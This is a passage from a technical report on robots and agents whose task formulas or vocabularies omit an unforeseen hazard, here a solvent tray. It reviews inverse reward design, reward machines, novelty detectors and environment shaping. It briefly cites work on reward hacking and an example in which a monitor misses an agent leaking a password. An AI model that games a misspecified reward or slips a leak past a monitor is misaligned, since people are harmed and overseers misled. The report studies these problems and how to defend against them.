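This would help in the solvent grid if the vocabulary were {goal, lava, solvent}. The robot could then consider both F goal AND G NOT lava and a stricter formula that adds G NOT solvent. The two accept the same runs in a source grid without solvent, so, by the reasoning of inverse reward design, the designer's choice of the first is no evidence against the second. Let q be the probability of the stricter formula. Under minimum regret, the run through the tray scores 1 − 2q. If the detour carries a 2% risk of lava, its expected score is 0.96 under both formulas, so the robot takes the detour whenever q exceeds 0.02. Under the most-likely criterion, it would drive through the tray unless q exceeded 0.5. (This example is original, as is the argument that follows.)

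The stricter formula can't be written in the vocabulary {goal, lava}. Even if the robot considers thousands of other formulas over these two propositions, each gives the run through the tray the same verdict as the same movements over clean floor, because the two runs produce the same trace. All four criteria depend only on these verdicts, so the two runs get the same score whatever the formulas' probabilities are. Planning against the worst formula would not help either. Shah and colleagues take the propositions and the labelling function as known. In their dinner-table task, the propositions record only whether each object is in its place, so a robot that chips a plate while putting it down satisfies all 25 formulas just as well as one that doesn't.

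A belief over weights for raw features can represent the danger if those features differ between solvent and clean floor, even if the designer doesn't know which feature matters. If a camera detects a colour that never occurred in the source grid, the posterior still includes rewards that penalise that colour, and worst-case planning takes them into account.

Recent work models other kinds of uncertainty. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) keeps a belief over the unknown transition probabilities but takes the formula and the labelling function as given. An agent like this could learn how slippery the floor is but would never be unsure about solvent. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) deals with traces that an observer may have recorded wrongly. It groups the traces that might correspond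 to each demonstration and looks for a small formula that accepts at least one trace in every group. This protects against errors in the labels but not against a missing proposition. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow specifications in new settings, describes a known labelling function as the typical assumption.

### The unexpected pot of gold

A robot that plans for the worst avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. In the solvent example, caution reduces the robot's return by 1.2 if the true weight is +1. If every route to the goal crosses the tray, crossing has a worst-case return of −0.3, so the robot stays where it is and gets 0. A real building contains many things that were not in the source environment, and a robot that avoided all of them would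 be useless.

A less strict planner can subtract a multiple of the variance from the average reward. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) compared this with worst-case planning and found that a multiple of 1 gave the best balance. The variance of the tray route's return is about 0.67, so with that multiple its score falls from 0.7 to 0.03 and the robot takes the detour. If there were no detour, the robot would cross the tray, since 0.03 is still better than 0. With a multiple below 0.3, it would cross even with a detour available, so the designer again has to choose a number. (These calculations are original to this report.)

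Liampas also reports "blindness to success", in which cautious agents stay near the start and ignore the goal. He warns that if the penalty for variance is high enough, an agent could even choose a harmful action because that action's reward is certain.

In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) measured the downside of caution in a more realistic simulation. A person drove a ground vehicle around a virtual village, keeping almost entirely to asphalt and never encountering mud. The vehicle then had to reach waypoints in areas with mud. The comparison below is with a standard method that learns a single reward from the same demonstrations.

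| Test | Time in mud, cautious | Time in mud, standard | Path length, cautious | Path length, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 31% | 336 | 327 |
| 2 | 0% | 17% | 436 | 267 |
| 3 | 0% | 90% | 455 | 465 |

Caution made the path 63% longer in the second test and little or no longer in the others. The standard method gave mud a weight of 0 because the demonstrations contained none, and it gave grass a negative weight, so it ranked mud above grass.

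The experiment doesn't fully test caution, though. The method assigns a terrain the lowest possible weight only if the uncertainty about it reaches 0.99. The uncertainty about mud was 0.981, so mud got its average weight of −0.687 instead. Ellis and colleagues allowed weights of −2, −1, 0 and 1, which already have a negative average. Judging from these reported settings, much of the protection may have come from the choice of range. Their method also needs a detector for mud, so mud was not an unnamed hazard.

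### Objectives the agent cannot consider

Inverse reward design works only if the candidate rewards include something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described by its red, green and blue colour values, where a weighted sum is unlikely to express that dirt is good, grass is bad and lava is terrible. If a clear solvent looks exactly like water, no set of weights on a camera image can give the two different rewards.

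Weighted sums also rule out some kinds of danger altogether, such as the gas that forms only when the robot drives through bleach and then into acid. A run that touches them in the opposite order has the same feature totals, so every candidate gives the two runs the same reward. Shah and colleagues cite this restriction to rewards without memory as a reason to work with formulas. A designer who wanted the benefits of both would need a belief over formulas whose propositions were themselves uncertain functions of raw observations. (The example and this suggestion are original.)

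A more worrying case is a familiar object that becomes dangerous in new circumstances. Suppose the source grid did have a solvent tray on the route, but in a sealed, empty building. The designer would not have minded the robot driving through it and would have given solvent a weight of 0. The robot would then assign 98% probability to solvent being harmless or good, as in the second posterior above, and would drive through a tray in an occupied building. To remain uncertain, it would need separate weights for trays with and without people nearby.

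### The cost of inference

Computing Z(w) requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written, to find how the robot would have behaved under it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of rewards. The other solves one planning problem, for the written reward in the training environment, then treats the resulting behaviour as β expert demonstrations and applies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour.

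The second approximation makes progress in inverse reinforcement learning relevant here. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid repeated planning by reversing the usual order of inference. Let Q(s, a) be the best expected return after action a in state s. Finding Q from a reward requires planning, but going back from Q to the reward takes one step:

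R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

Their method learns a probability distribution over Q and uses this equation to get a distribution over rewards. They describe it as the first Bayesian method of this kind to train on raw pixels, and they tested it on gridworlds, driving and two Atari games.

Nobody has shown that this would scale inverse reward design to a robot with a camera. Bajgar and colleagues caution that their method trains its uncertainty only where it has data, and they recommend adding states that the expert never visited. If those states all came from the source grid, solvent would be missing from them too, and the robot could be confident about the tray without good reason.

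### Asking the designer

The robot could also ask someone before deciding whether to avoid the tray or drive through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be essential. In Liampas's system, each question presents several reward functions, and a person chooses the one that produces the best behaviour in a given environment. The software picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty the most. It collects new environments in batches as the robot encounters them, asks about each batch, and uses the updated probabilities for the next.

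To simulate surprises, Liampas kept some features at 0 in the early batches and let them vary later. The robot reached optimal performance after about 40 answers, compared with at most 30 when all the features varied from the start. While the robot was still very unsure, cautious planning almost halved the variance of its return. These results suggest a few dozen answers can be enough to learn about a surprise, at least on a 12 × 12 grid. But the "person" was a program that knew the true reward, and the robot's list had places for the late features from the start.

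In the solvent grid, one question could compare a reward with a tray weight of 0 and another with −1. The designer would choose between a route through the tray and one around it, and wouldn't need to have thought of solvent beforehand. They would still need to know about the fumes, or at least suspect enough to check. The question is possible only if the robot has a feature that distinguishes the tray from clean floor.

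Two recent papers correct a written reward instead of inferring a range of alternatives from it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this with feedback. In a pandemic simulation where the penalty for critical cases was 20 times too low, repairing the reward took less data than learning one from scratch. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims to weaken the agent's learning wherever the written reward is likely to be far from the true one. For solvent, this works only if the software can detect that a reward of 0 for entering the tray may be wrong.

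### Expectations instead of rewards

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) question whether there is a single true reward to infer. Suppose one switch takes a robot to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the user has confused the two. Any reward that makes the robot press the safe switch will look wrong to the user. They conclude that inverse reward design cannot work in such cases, because it looks for one reward that suits both the user's picture of the environment and the real one.

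This objection applies when the user is wrong about what actions do. It is weaker in the solvent grid, where a reward that penalises solvent would suit both environments, but the designer had no reason to write one.

Their alternative is to infer which states the user expects the robot to visit or avoid. They assume that the robot knows the user's model of the task, and they proceed in three steps:

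1. Find the states that no optimal policy visits in the user's model. The user may want the robot to avoid these.
2. Find the states that every optimal policy visits. The user may want the robot to visit these.
3. Look for a policy that meets all these possible expectations in the real environment. If there is none, ask the user about the states that cause the conflict, and repeat.

In gridworlds with up to 144 squares, Mechergui and Sreedharan's method needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average. It never violated an expectation, but this guarantee depends on correct answers and an accurate model of the user. A method based on inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The comparison is not quite fair, because Mechergui and Sreedharan's version of that method replaced the posterior with one fixed reward and had no cautious planning.

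The method's protection against solvent depends on the list of states. This analysis follows from the published algorithm, but the experiments do not test it. Suppose the list includes a state for being in solvent, which the user believes the robot will never encounter. No optimal policy in the user's model visits that state, so the robot has a reason to avoid it or ask about it. If the user's model instead records only the robot's square, every optimal policy takes the 6-step route, and the method infers that the user may want the robot to visit each square on it, including the one with the tray. The route through the solvent then meets every inferred expectation, so the robot takes it without asking.

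In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) no longer assume that the robot knows the user's exact model. Instead, they consider a set of possible models and look for states that every successful route must pass through in at least one of those models. For example, a tourist who asks for a route to a museum may not mention wanting to cross the river because they don't know that the city has a metro. The robot asks about such states only when it cannot visit them all, and it chooses questions to minimise their expected cost. Tulli and colleagues argue that people can recognise what they want even if they can't list it in advance. But the method infers only states the user wants the robot to visit, not dangers to avoid, and the user's possible models all share the robot's list of states.

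## Enlarging the vocabulary or forbidding the unfamiliar

Every method in the previous section needs some feature or state that distinguishes the tray from clean floor. A designer who knows about the tray can provide one by adding a "solvent" proposition, and a method such as GenZ-LTL may then avoid the tray without retraining. If the designer doesn't know about the tray, the proposition has to come from somewhere else. Whether it gets added depends on who or what chooses the propositions, what information is used to choose them, and whether they are chosen before or after anyone has seen the new environment. Another option is to forbid everything unfamiliar without naming the danger.

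### Propositions written by a language model

Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, let a language model write both the propositions and the reward machine. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, then acts as the labelling function. The method has four steps:

1. The language model reads a description of the scene and of all the tasks planned for it, and writes one list of propositions for all of them.
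2. For each task, it writes small reward machines for the parts that don't depend on each other, and software combines them into one.
3. The vision-language model goes through recorded images and marks where each proposition holds.
4. Because these labels contain errors, the software keeps a probability for each machine state instead of assuming that it knows the current one. The reward at each step is the change in the total that it expects the machine to have paid out so far.

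A standard learning algorithm then trains the policy. Parac and colleagues tested the method on 12 tasks in three environments and compared it with three methods that don't use reward machines. One of these imitates recorded behaviour, and the other two ask a vision-language model to judge the whole task. RM-VLM had the highest success rate on every task. Four of the tasks show the range:

| Task | RM-VLM | Best of the other three |
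|---|---|---|
| Grid: visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order, avoiding triangles | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Robot arm: put a cube in a drawer | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| Robot arm: close a drawer and a window, then lock both | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 3D room: pick up three balls in order, never a box | 0.56 | 0.18 |

The policies in these tests used propositions and reward machines that experts had written. Parac and colleagues separately tested the ones the language model wrote, with ten runs per task. Its propositions covered everything the tasks needed in every run. Of its 120 reward machines, 114 were equivalent to the experts' versions and the other six were malformed.

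These are good results for turning a task description into a formal task, but they don't help with solvent. The prompt tells the language model to include only propositions that are necessary for the tasks, and the model complied almost perfectly, since 172 of its 173 propositions later appeared in a reward machine. For "reach the goal, avoid lava", the right answer to this prompt is a proposition for the goal and one for lava, even if the scene description mentions a tray of solvent. (This is an inference from the prompt.)

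A designer could change the prompt to ask for anything in the scene that might hurt someone. A language model should be able to identify that solvent gives off fumes, and the designer could repeat the request for every new building. This seems the most promising way to get a proposition for a danger that the designer has overlooked, but the experiments by Parac and colleagues don't test it. The method would fail if the person describing the building left out the tray.

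The new proposition would also need a reliable detector. In the robot-arm environment, the vision-language model was right 99.3% of the time about whether the cube was in the drawer, but only 59.0% of the time about whether the window was fully open. Always answering "no" to the window question would have been right 63.9% of the time. Such labeling errors explain most of the poor result on the closing and locking task, where success rose from 0.53 to 0.97 with true labels. A different learning algorithm reached 0.92 with the faulty labels.

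Step 4 reduces the effect of errors by using facts about the environment. In the grid, every coloured object is also a circle or a triangle, so "red" can never be true by itself. In one worked example, the vision-language model reports red with no shape. The software concludes, with 94% probability, that a machine waiting for a red object should stay where it is. When 2% of labels were wrong, this approach raised the success rate on the task of avoiding triangles to 0.85, from 0.70 for software that trusted every label. But it could backfire in a new environment. A red stain on the floor has a colour and no shape, and the software would dismiss a correct report of it as a mistake. (The stain is an original example.)

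### Detectors learned from labelled runs

Li and colleagues let people choose the propositions and automate the detectors. Their method, Ground-Compose-Reinforce, trains a neural network on recorded runs labelled with a fixed vocabulary, so that it learns to predict the labels. The agent can then be given any reward machine over the same vocabulary. As it practises in the environment, it feeds the predicted labels into the machine and learns from the resulting rewards, so nobody has to supply rewards by hand.

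Rewards can be too rare to learn from, so the method also estimates how close the agent is to making each proposition true and to making it false. It combines these estimates by taking the smaller one for AND and the larger one for OR. Five propositions can form more than four billion (2³²) logically different conditions, but they need only ten estimates.

This approach works well for new combinations of known propositions. In a simulation with a robot arm, two drawers and three boxes, no recorded run involved more than one box. The agent still learned to pick up all three in order. On a task that rewarded holding up the red box for as long as possible, it scored 1,538, compared with 736 for the best recorded run. Three methods that learned whole tasks at once scored 0 on every task in this environment.

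The solvent is new in a different way. The designers chose the vocabulary before anyone labelled the runs, so a danger they overlooked has no label in the data. The network has never seen a tray, so its output is hard to predict. It might output lava, which would keep the robot away by luck, or the goal, which would make the robot stop in the solvent. (This application is original to this report.) Li and colleagues acknowledge that a formal language is unambiguous only given its propositions, and that ambiguity in the propositions remains a concern.

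### Symbols learned from rewards

Dewidar and Umili's fully learnable neural reward machines don't need a predefined vocabulary. One network converts each observation into probabilities over a set of unnamed symbols. Learned tables then give the next machine state and the reward. Dewidar and Umili train the whole system to predict the rewards the agent has observed, and the agent uses the machine state as its memory.

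Dewidar and Umili tested this on navigation tasks with five symbols, using either coordinates or images as observations. The agent generally earned more reward than an agent with a recurrent neural network, a common kind of learned memory. The advantage was largest on tasks with items that the agent always had to avoid. They attribute this to the immediate negative reward for touching such an item, which makes it easy to learn which observations matter.

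The solvent gives no such signal. As noted earlier, a separate symbol for it would not improve the predictions if the tray and clean floor always bring the same rewards. It could even make them worse. If the number of symbols is only just enough for the task, a symbol for solvent would displace one that the system needs. (This is an inference from the training objective.)

The argument applies even if the solvent stops the robot's motors. A stopped robot gets no reward because it never reaches the goal, and the existing symbols are enough to show this failure. The agent may learn from its low returns to go around the tray, but a person who inspected the learned machine would find no reference to solvent in it.

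Training a system to predict what happens next, rather than to predict rewards, would make it more likely to distinguish the tray from clean floor. If people fall ill near the tray but not near clean floor, a model that treats the two alike will make worse predictions.

### Large vocabularies in learned planning models

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) argue in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that planning models learned from data make incomplete goals more likely but may also help to repair them.

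People who build a planning model by hand usually write the goal at the same time. They know every fluent (a proposition in the model that actions can change) and have had to think about the part of the world they are modelling. Someone who writes a goal for a learned model may not know every fluent or have thought about that part of the world. Klassen and colleagues list six reasons why a goal might be incomplete. The examples and the last column here are original to this report.

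| Reason | Example | Would a larger vocabulary help? |
|---|---|---|
| The designer doesn't realise that a side effect is possible | Nobody has thought about fumes | Only if software looks for changes that the goal doesn't mention |
| The designer misunderstands what a fluent refers to | "Spill" is true only above one litre | No |
| The designer doesn't know that a fluent exists | The model includes "fumes", but the designer hasn't noticed it | No, because a longer list makes this more likely |
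| The vocabulary has no suitable fluent | The model has nothing for solvent, fumes or injuries | Yes |
| The model wrongly treats the side effect as impossible | The model predicts that fumes stay in the tray | No |
| The user expects the system to have common sense | The user assumes that it will not injure people | Only if the system also knows what people want |

General-purpose models with very large vocabularies could help. If "fumes" and "injured" are among the fluents, software can predict that the tray route will change them, even though the goal mentions neither. It can then look for another plan or ask the user. The position paper by Klassen and colleagues reports no experiments, and people wrote the fluents by hand for its main example, the truck that leaks oil. Klassen and colleagues also stress that the software must first learn a rich enough vocabulary, and they recommend learning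 more effects of each action than the current goal requires.

A large vocabulary isn't enough if the planner only counts changes. Suppose the robot leaves wheel marks on every square it enters, and the model has a fluent for each mark. The 10-step detour changes ten of these fluents. The 6-step route changes six, plus one each for spilled solvent, fumes and an injury, which makes nine. A planner that changes as few fluents as possible would send the robot through the tray. (This example is original.) The planner needs information about which changes matter, such as the goals of other people in the building.

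Klassen and colleagues discuss one remedy that can work even when the model has no fluent for the danger. The software generates a varied set of plans and the user picks one, so someone who knows about the fumes can choose the detour. But choosing takes time, and the user has to notice what is on each route.

The four approaches differ in where the propositions come from and in what would add one for solvent:

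| Approach | Who or what chooses the propositions, and when | What would add solvent |
|---|---|---|
| RM-VLM | A language model, from descriptions of the scene and tasks, before training | A prompt that asks about dangers, and a scene description that includes the tray |
| Ground-Compose-Reinforce | People, before labelling the recorded runs | Someone who thinks of solvent |
| Fully learnable neural reward machines | The training process, from observations and rewards | A reward that depends on entering solvent |
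| Learned planning models | People or model-learning software, usually before anyone writes the goal | Data in which solvent has visible effects |

Only the first two depend on someone foreseeing the danger or describing it in words. The other two need experience of the danger, which the source environment could provide only if it contained solvent.

### Help from people in the new environment

People who live or work in the target environment often have knowledge that the designer and the robot lack. The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* gives three reasons why agents start without this knowledge: harmful side effects are inherently hard to identify in advance, the agent may work in settings that differ from those of its training and testing, and some effects are harmful only because they violate preferences that vary between people and cultures.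 The first two reasons apply to the solvent.

The survey also describes problems with learning from people's feedback. Collecting it is expensive, it may be biased or late, and the agent may not represent the world as people do. Delay is a particular problem with fumes. If someone falls ill hours after the robot has passed, the robot may have crossed hundreds of squares by then, and no one can tell from the complaint which square caused the illness.

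In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose that people change the environment instead of the robot. The robot plans its task as usual and shows a person some sample runs. If the side effects are worse than the person will tolerate, they pick the change to the environment with the highest value of

(penalty before the change) − (penalty after it) − (cost of the change).

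The robot then plans again. If it can no longer do its task well enough, the person undoes the change and tries another. The process ends when the side effects are tolerable or no worthwhile change is left.

In the main test, a simulated robot pushes a box across a room on a 15 × 15 grid. It incurs a hidden penalty of 5 for dragging the box over a rug or knocking over a vase. Covering the rug with a protective sheet costs 0.2 per unit of area, and removing the rug costs 0.4 per unit. For a ten-unit rug and a single penalty of 5, the sheet has a net value of 3 and removal has a net value of 1. (This calculation is this report's own.) Using at most five sample runs, the method found a change to the environment that prevented the side effects without altering the robot's policy. A robot that only stopped taking actions a person had disapproved of caused about as much damage as one with no feedback,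 because the replacement actions could be just as bad.

The method started with correct penalties and a list of 24 possible changes, so the test doesn't show whether people can spot side effects for themselves. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also asked people whether they would make such changes, and analysed 180 responses for each of two settings. About 74% of respondents were willing to put down a protective sheet for a household robot, and 92.5% were willing to install a pothole sensor in a self-driving car. Around three in five of those willing would pay for the item themselves, at $10 for the sheet and $50 for the sensor.

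The obvious change for the solvent is to put a lid on the tray. The robot would take the same 6-step route, with the same formula, detectors and policy, and nobody would be hurt. This may well be the easiest fix for any danger that someone has noticed. But Saisubramanian and Zilberstein assume that the side effects are not safety-critical, which is not true of toxic fumes, and the protection lasts only until someone takes the lid off.

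### Forbidding everything unfamiliar

All of these repairs need someone or something to recognise the danger. A designer can avoid this by listing what the agent may do and forbidding everything else, a strategy Barke and Murali (2026) discuss in *Agents as Software* for AI agents that use software tools. In their example, an agent must reply to an email after reading it. It reads the email, leaks a password and then replies. A monitor that records only the reading and sending of emails misses the leak because its vocabulary has no event for it. If the specification instead permits only reading and replying, the monitor can flag the leak even if nobody thought of passwords.

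This is easier for a software agent that acts through a known list of tools than for a robot. Driving north is an ordinary action for the robot, and it is harmful in the new grid because of what lies to the north. The restriction therefore has to apply to states. One way is to add a proposition "familiar", which is true when the robot's observation closely resembles one from the source environment, and use the formula

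F goal AND G NOT lava AND G familiar.

The detector for "familiar" is a novelty detector, which needs only examples of what is normal, so the designer can build it before seeing the target environment. In the target grid, clean floor now has the label {familiar} and the tray has the label {}. Removing the solvent would change the label, so by the earlier definition the solvent is no longer unnamed, even though nobody has thought of it.

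An invented example shows what this costs. Suppose that a new building has 200 cells. The detector flags 95% of unfamiliar cells and 5% of familiar ones, which gives these averages:

| Kind of cell | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 130 | 6.5 | 123.5 |
| Unfamiliar and harmless | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Unfamiliar and dangerous | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 200 | 73 | 127 |

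The formula puts 73 cells off limits, of which 9.5 (13%) are dangerous. It provides a lot of protection, because the share of dangerous cells falls from 5% in the whole building to 0.4% in the part the robot may enter. But it also closes more than a third of the building, mostly unnecessarily. A perfect novelty detector would barely improve this, because most new things are harmless. Only 14% of the 70 unfamiliar cells it would flag are dangerous.

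Errors also add up along a route. If they are independent, a path over ten familiar cells has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and the detector has the same chance of missing at least one of the ten dangerous cells. In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, since a detector that mistakes one solvent tray for clean floor will probably mistake the next one too.

Different lighting in the new building might make every cell look unfamiliar, including the robot's starting cell. G familiar would then be false from the first step, so no behaviour could satisfy the formula. Risk-averse planning handles this better, because it can weigh unfamiliar terrain against the value of finishing the task.

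The detector may be more useful for deciding what a person should inspect. Someone who checked only the 73 flagged cells would inspect 37% of the building and find 95% of the dangerous cells. They could then mark the harmless cells as familiar, and the robot could use most of the building again.

### Familiar things in dangerous places

The example assumes that every dangerous cell looks unfamiliar. If ten of the 130 familiar cells were dangerous too, the detector would flag only 5% of those ten on average, leaving 9.5 open to the robot.

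Familiar things cause real accidents. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* describes a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and caught it. The problem became apparent only after people in Asia started using the product. A novelty detector that made the same mistake would not have flagged the hair, because dust is what a vacuum cleaner encounters most. The survey's other main example is a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians because it doesn't slow down for puddles. Such a car could have encountered many puddles and many pedestrians in testing without ever encountering both together.

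A designer could make the detector flag new combinations of objects as well as new objects. But 20 kinds of object form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the source environment will contain only some of these. A detector that considers more combinations will therefore flag more harmless ones.

### Propositions for harm itself

The atomic predicates that Barke and Murali describe play the same role as propositions. They range from exact ones, such as comparisons between numbers, to ordinary phrases, such as "rotten food" for an agent that cooks. A language model can decide whether such a phrase applies, or write a program that does. This suggests adding a proposition such as "dangerous to people nearby", which covers solvent, acid and many other things without listing them.

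A danger detector with the same error rates as the novelty detector would flag 9.5 of the ten dangerous cells and 9.5 of the 190 harmless ones, so half of the flagged cells would be dangerous instead of 13%. (This comparison is original.) Such a detector may not be achievable. A novelty detector needs examples only from the source environment, but a danger detector needs information about hazards, such as the fact that an open tray of clear liquid may give off toxic fumes.

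Barke and Murali point out two further difficulties. The same run can produce different logs, depending on how someone converts it into events. Suppose an agent may not acquire a resource twice without releasing it in between, and it lends the resource to a helper. The run obeys the rule if the log records a release before the helper starts, and breaks it if the release appears only after the helper has finished. A robot's labels can similarly depend on timing. If they update once a second, the robot could cross a narrow strip of solvent between updates, and the labels would miss it even if the vocabulary included "solvent".

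The other difficulty is that some harms are hard to state formally. Barke and Murali think that formulas may express privacy and fairness, but doubt that they can capture a rule against graphic images, because what counts as graphic depends on the culture. Injury is easier to define than graphic content, but whether a robot frightens people or makes a ward feel less peaceful is not. A longer list of propositions may be the wrong tool for harms of this kind.

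### Can a vocabulary be complete?

A bounded environment has a limited number of states, and someone can list them. A finite vocabulary could arguably be complete for such an environment, even if the wider world can always produce another danger.

The reply is correct for a single finite environment, where, as noted earlier, one proposition per state names every hazard. Far fewer will do if the designer uses them as a code. Eight propositions have 2⁸ = 256 possible label sets, which is enough to give each of 200 cells its own. But reuse needs one vocabulary that is complete for all the environments in which the formula will apply. (This analysis is original.)

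There are also too many states for a person to list and inspect. If each of the 200 cells can be empty or contain one of ten kinds of object, there are 11²⁰⁰ arrangements, a number with more than 200 digits. A person can instead check the ten kinds of object and the 45 pairs of different kinds, which is a sensible safety procedure. But the checklist's vocabulary can also leave out a hazard. Someone who writes "tray" for both an empty tray and an open tray of solvent has made the same omission as the formula. The list may also be out of date after the next delivery.

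Enumeration is therefore realistic in places like a fenced-off factory cell, where the operator controls everything that enters and can check it against the vocabulary. The argument that the vocabulary is incomplete is stronger in an ordinary building.

### Can automatically generated levels reveal the omission?

Training a robot in varied environments can reveal a missing proposition only if some of those environments contain the hazard it describes. Software can generate environments automatically, as Furelos-Blanco and colleagues do for their pairings of reward machines with grid layouts, but a generator that builds levels from floor, walls, goals and lava will never produce solvent, however many levels it makes.

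Adding solvent to the generator is not enough if the formula provides the only score. Suppose, as an invented example, that the generator favours levels where the robot's return falls furthest below the best possible return. The earlier returns were 0.774 for the route through the tray and 0.630 for the detour. A robot that drives through the tray already gets the best possible return, so the generator moves on to other levels. A robot that takes the safe detour falls short by 0.144, so the generator gives it more levels with trays until it learns to drive through them.

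If the solvent stopped the robot's motors half the time, the route through the tray would have an average return of 0.387. A robot that took it would fall short by 0.243, and the extra practice would teach it to go around. Like AutoSpec, the method responds to dangers that block the task but not to those that only injure people.

Generated levels become more useful when someone watches the runs. If a tray lies on the robot's route in 10% of levels, a person who watches 20 random runs has an 88% chance of seeing the robot drive through a tray at least once. They would still need to recognise that the liquid in the tray is dangerous.
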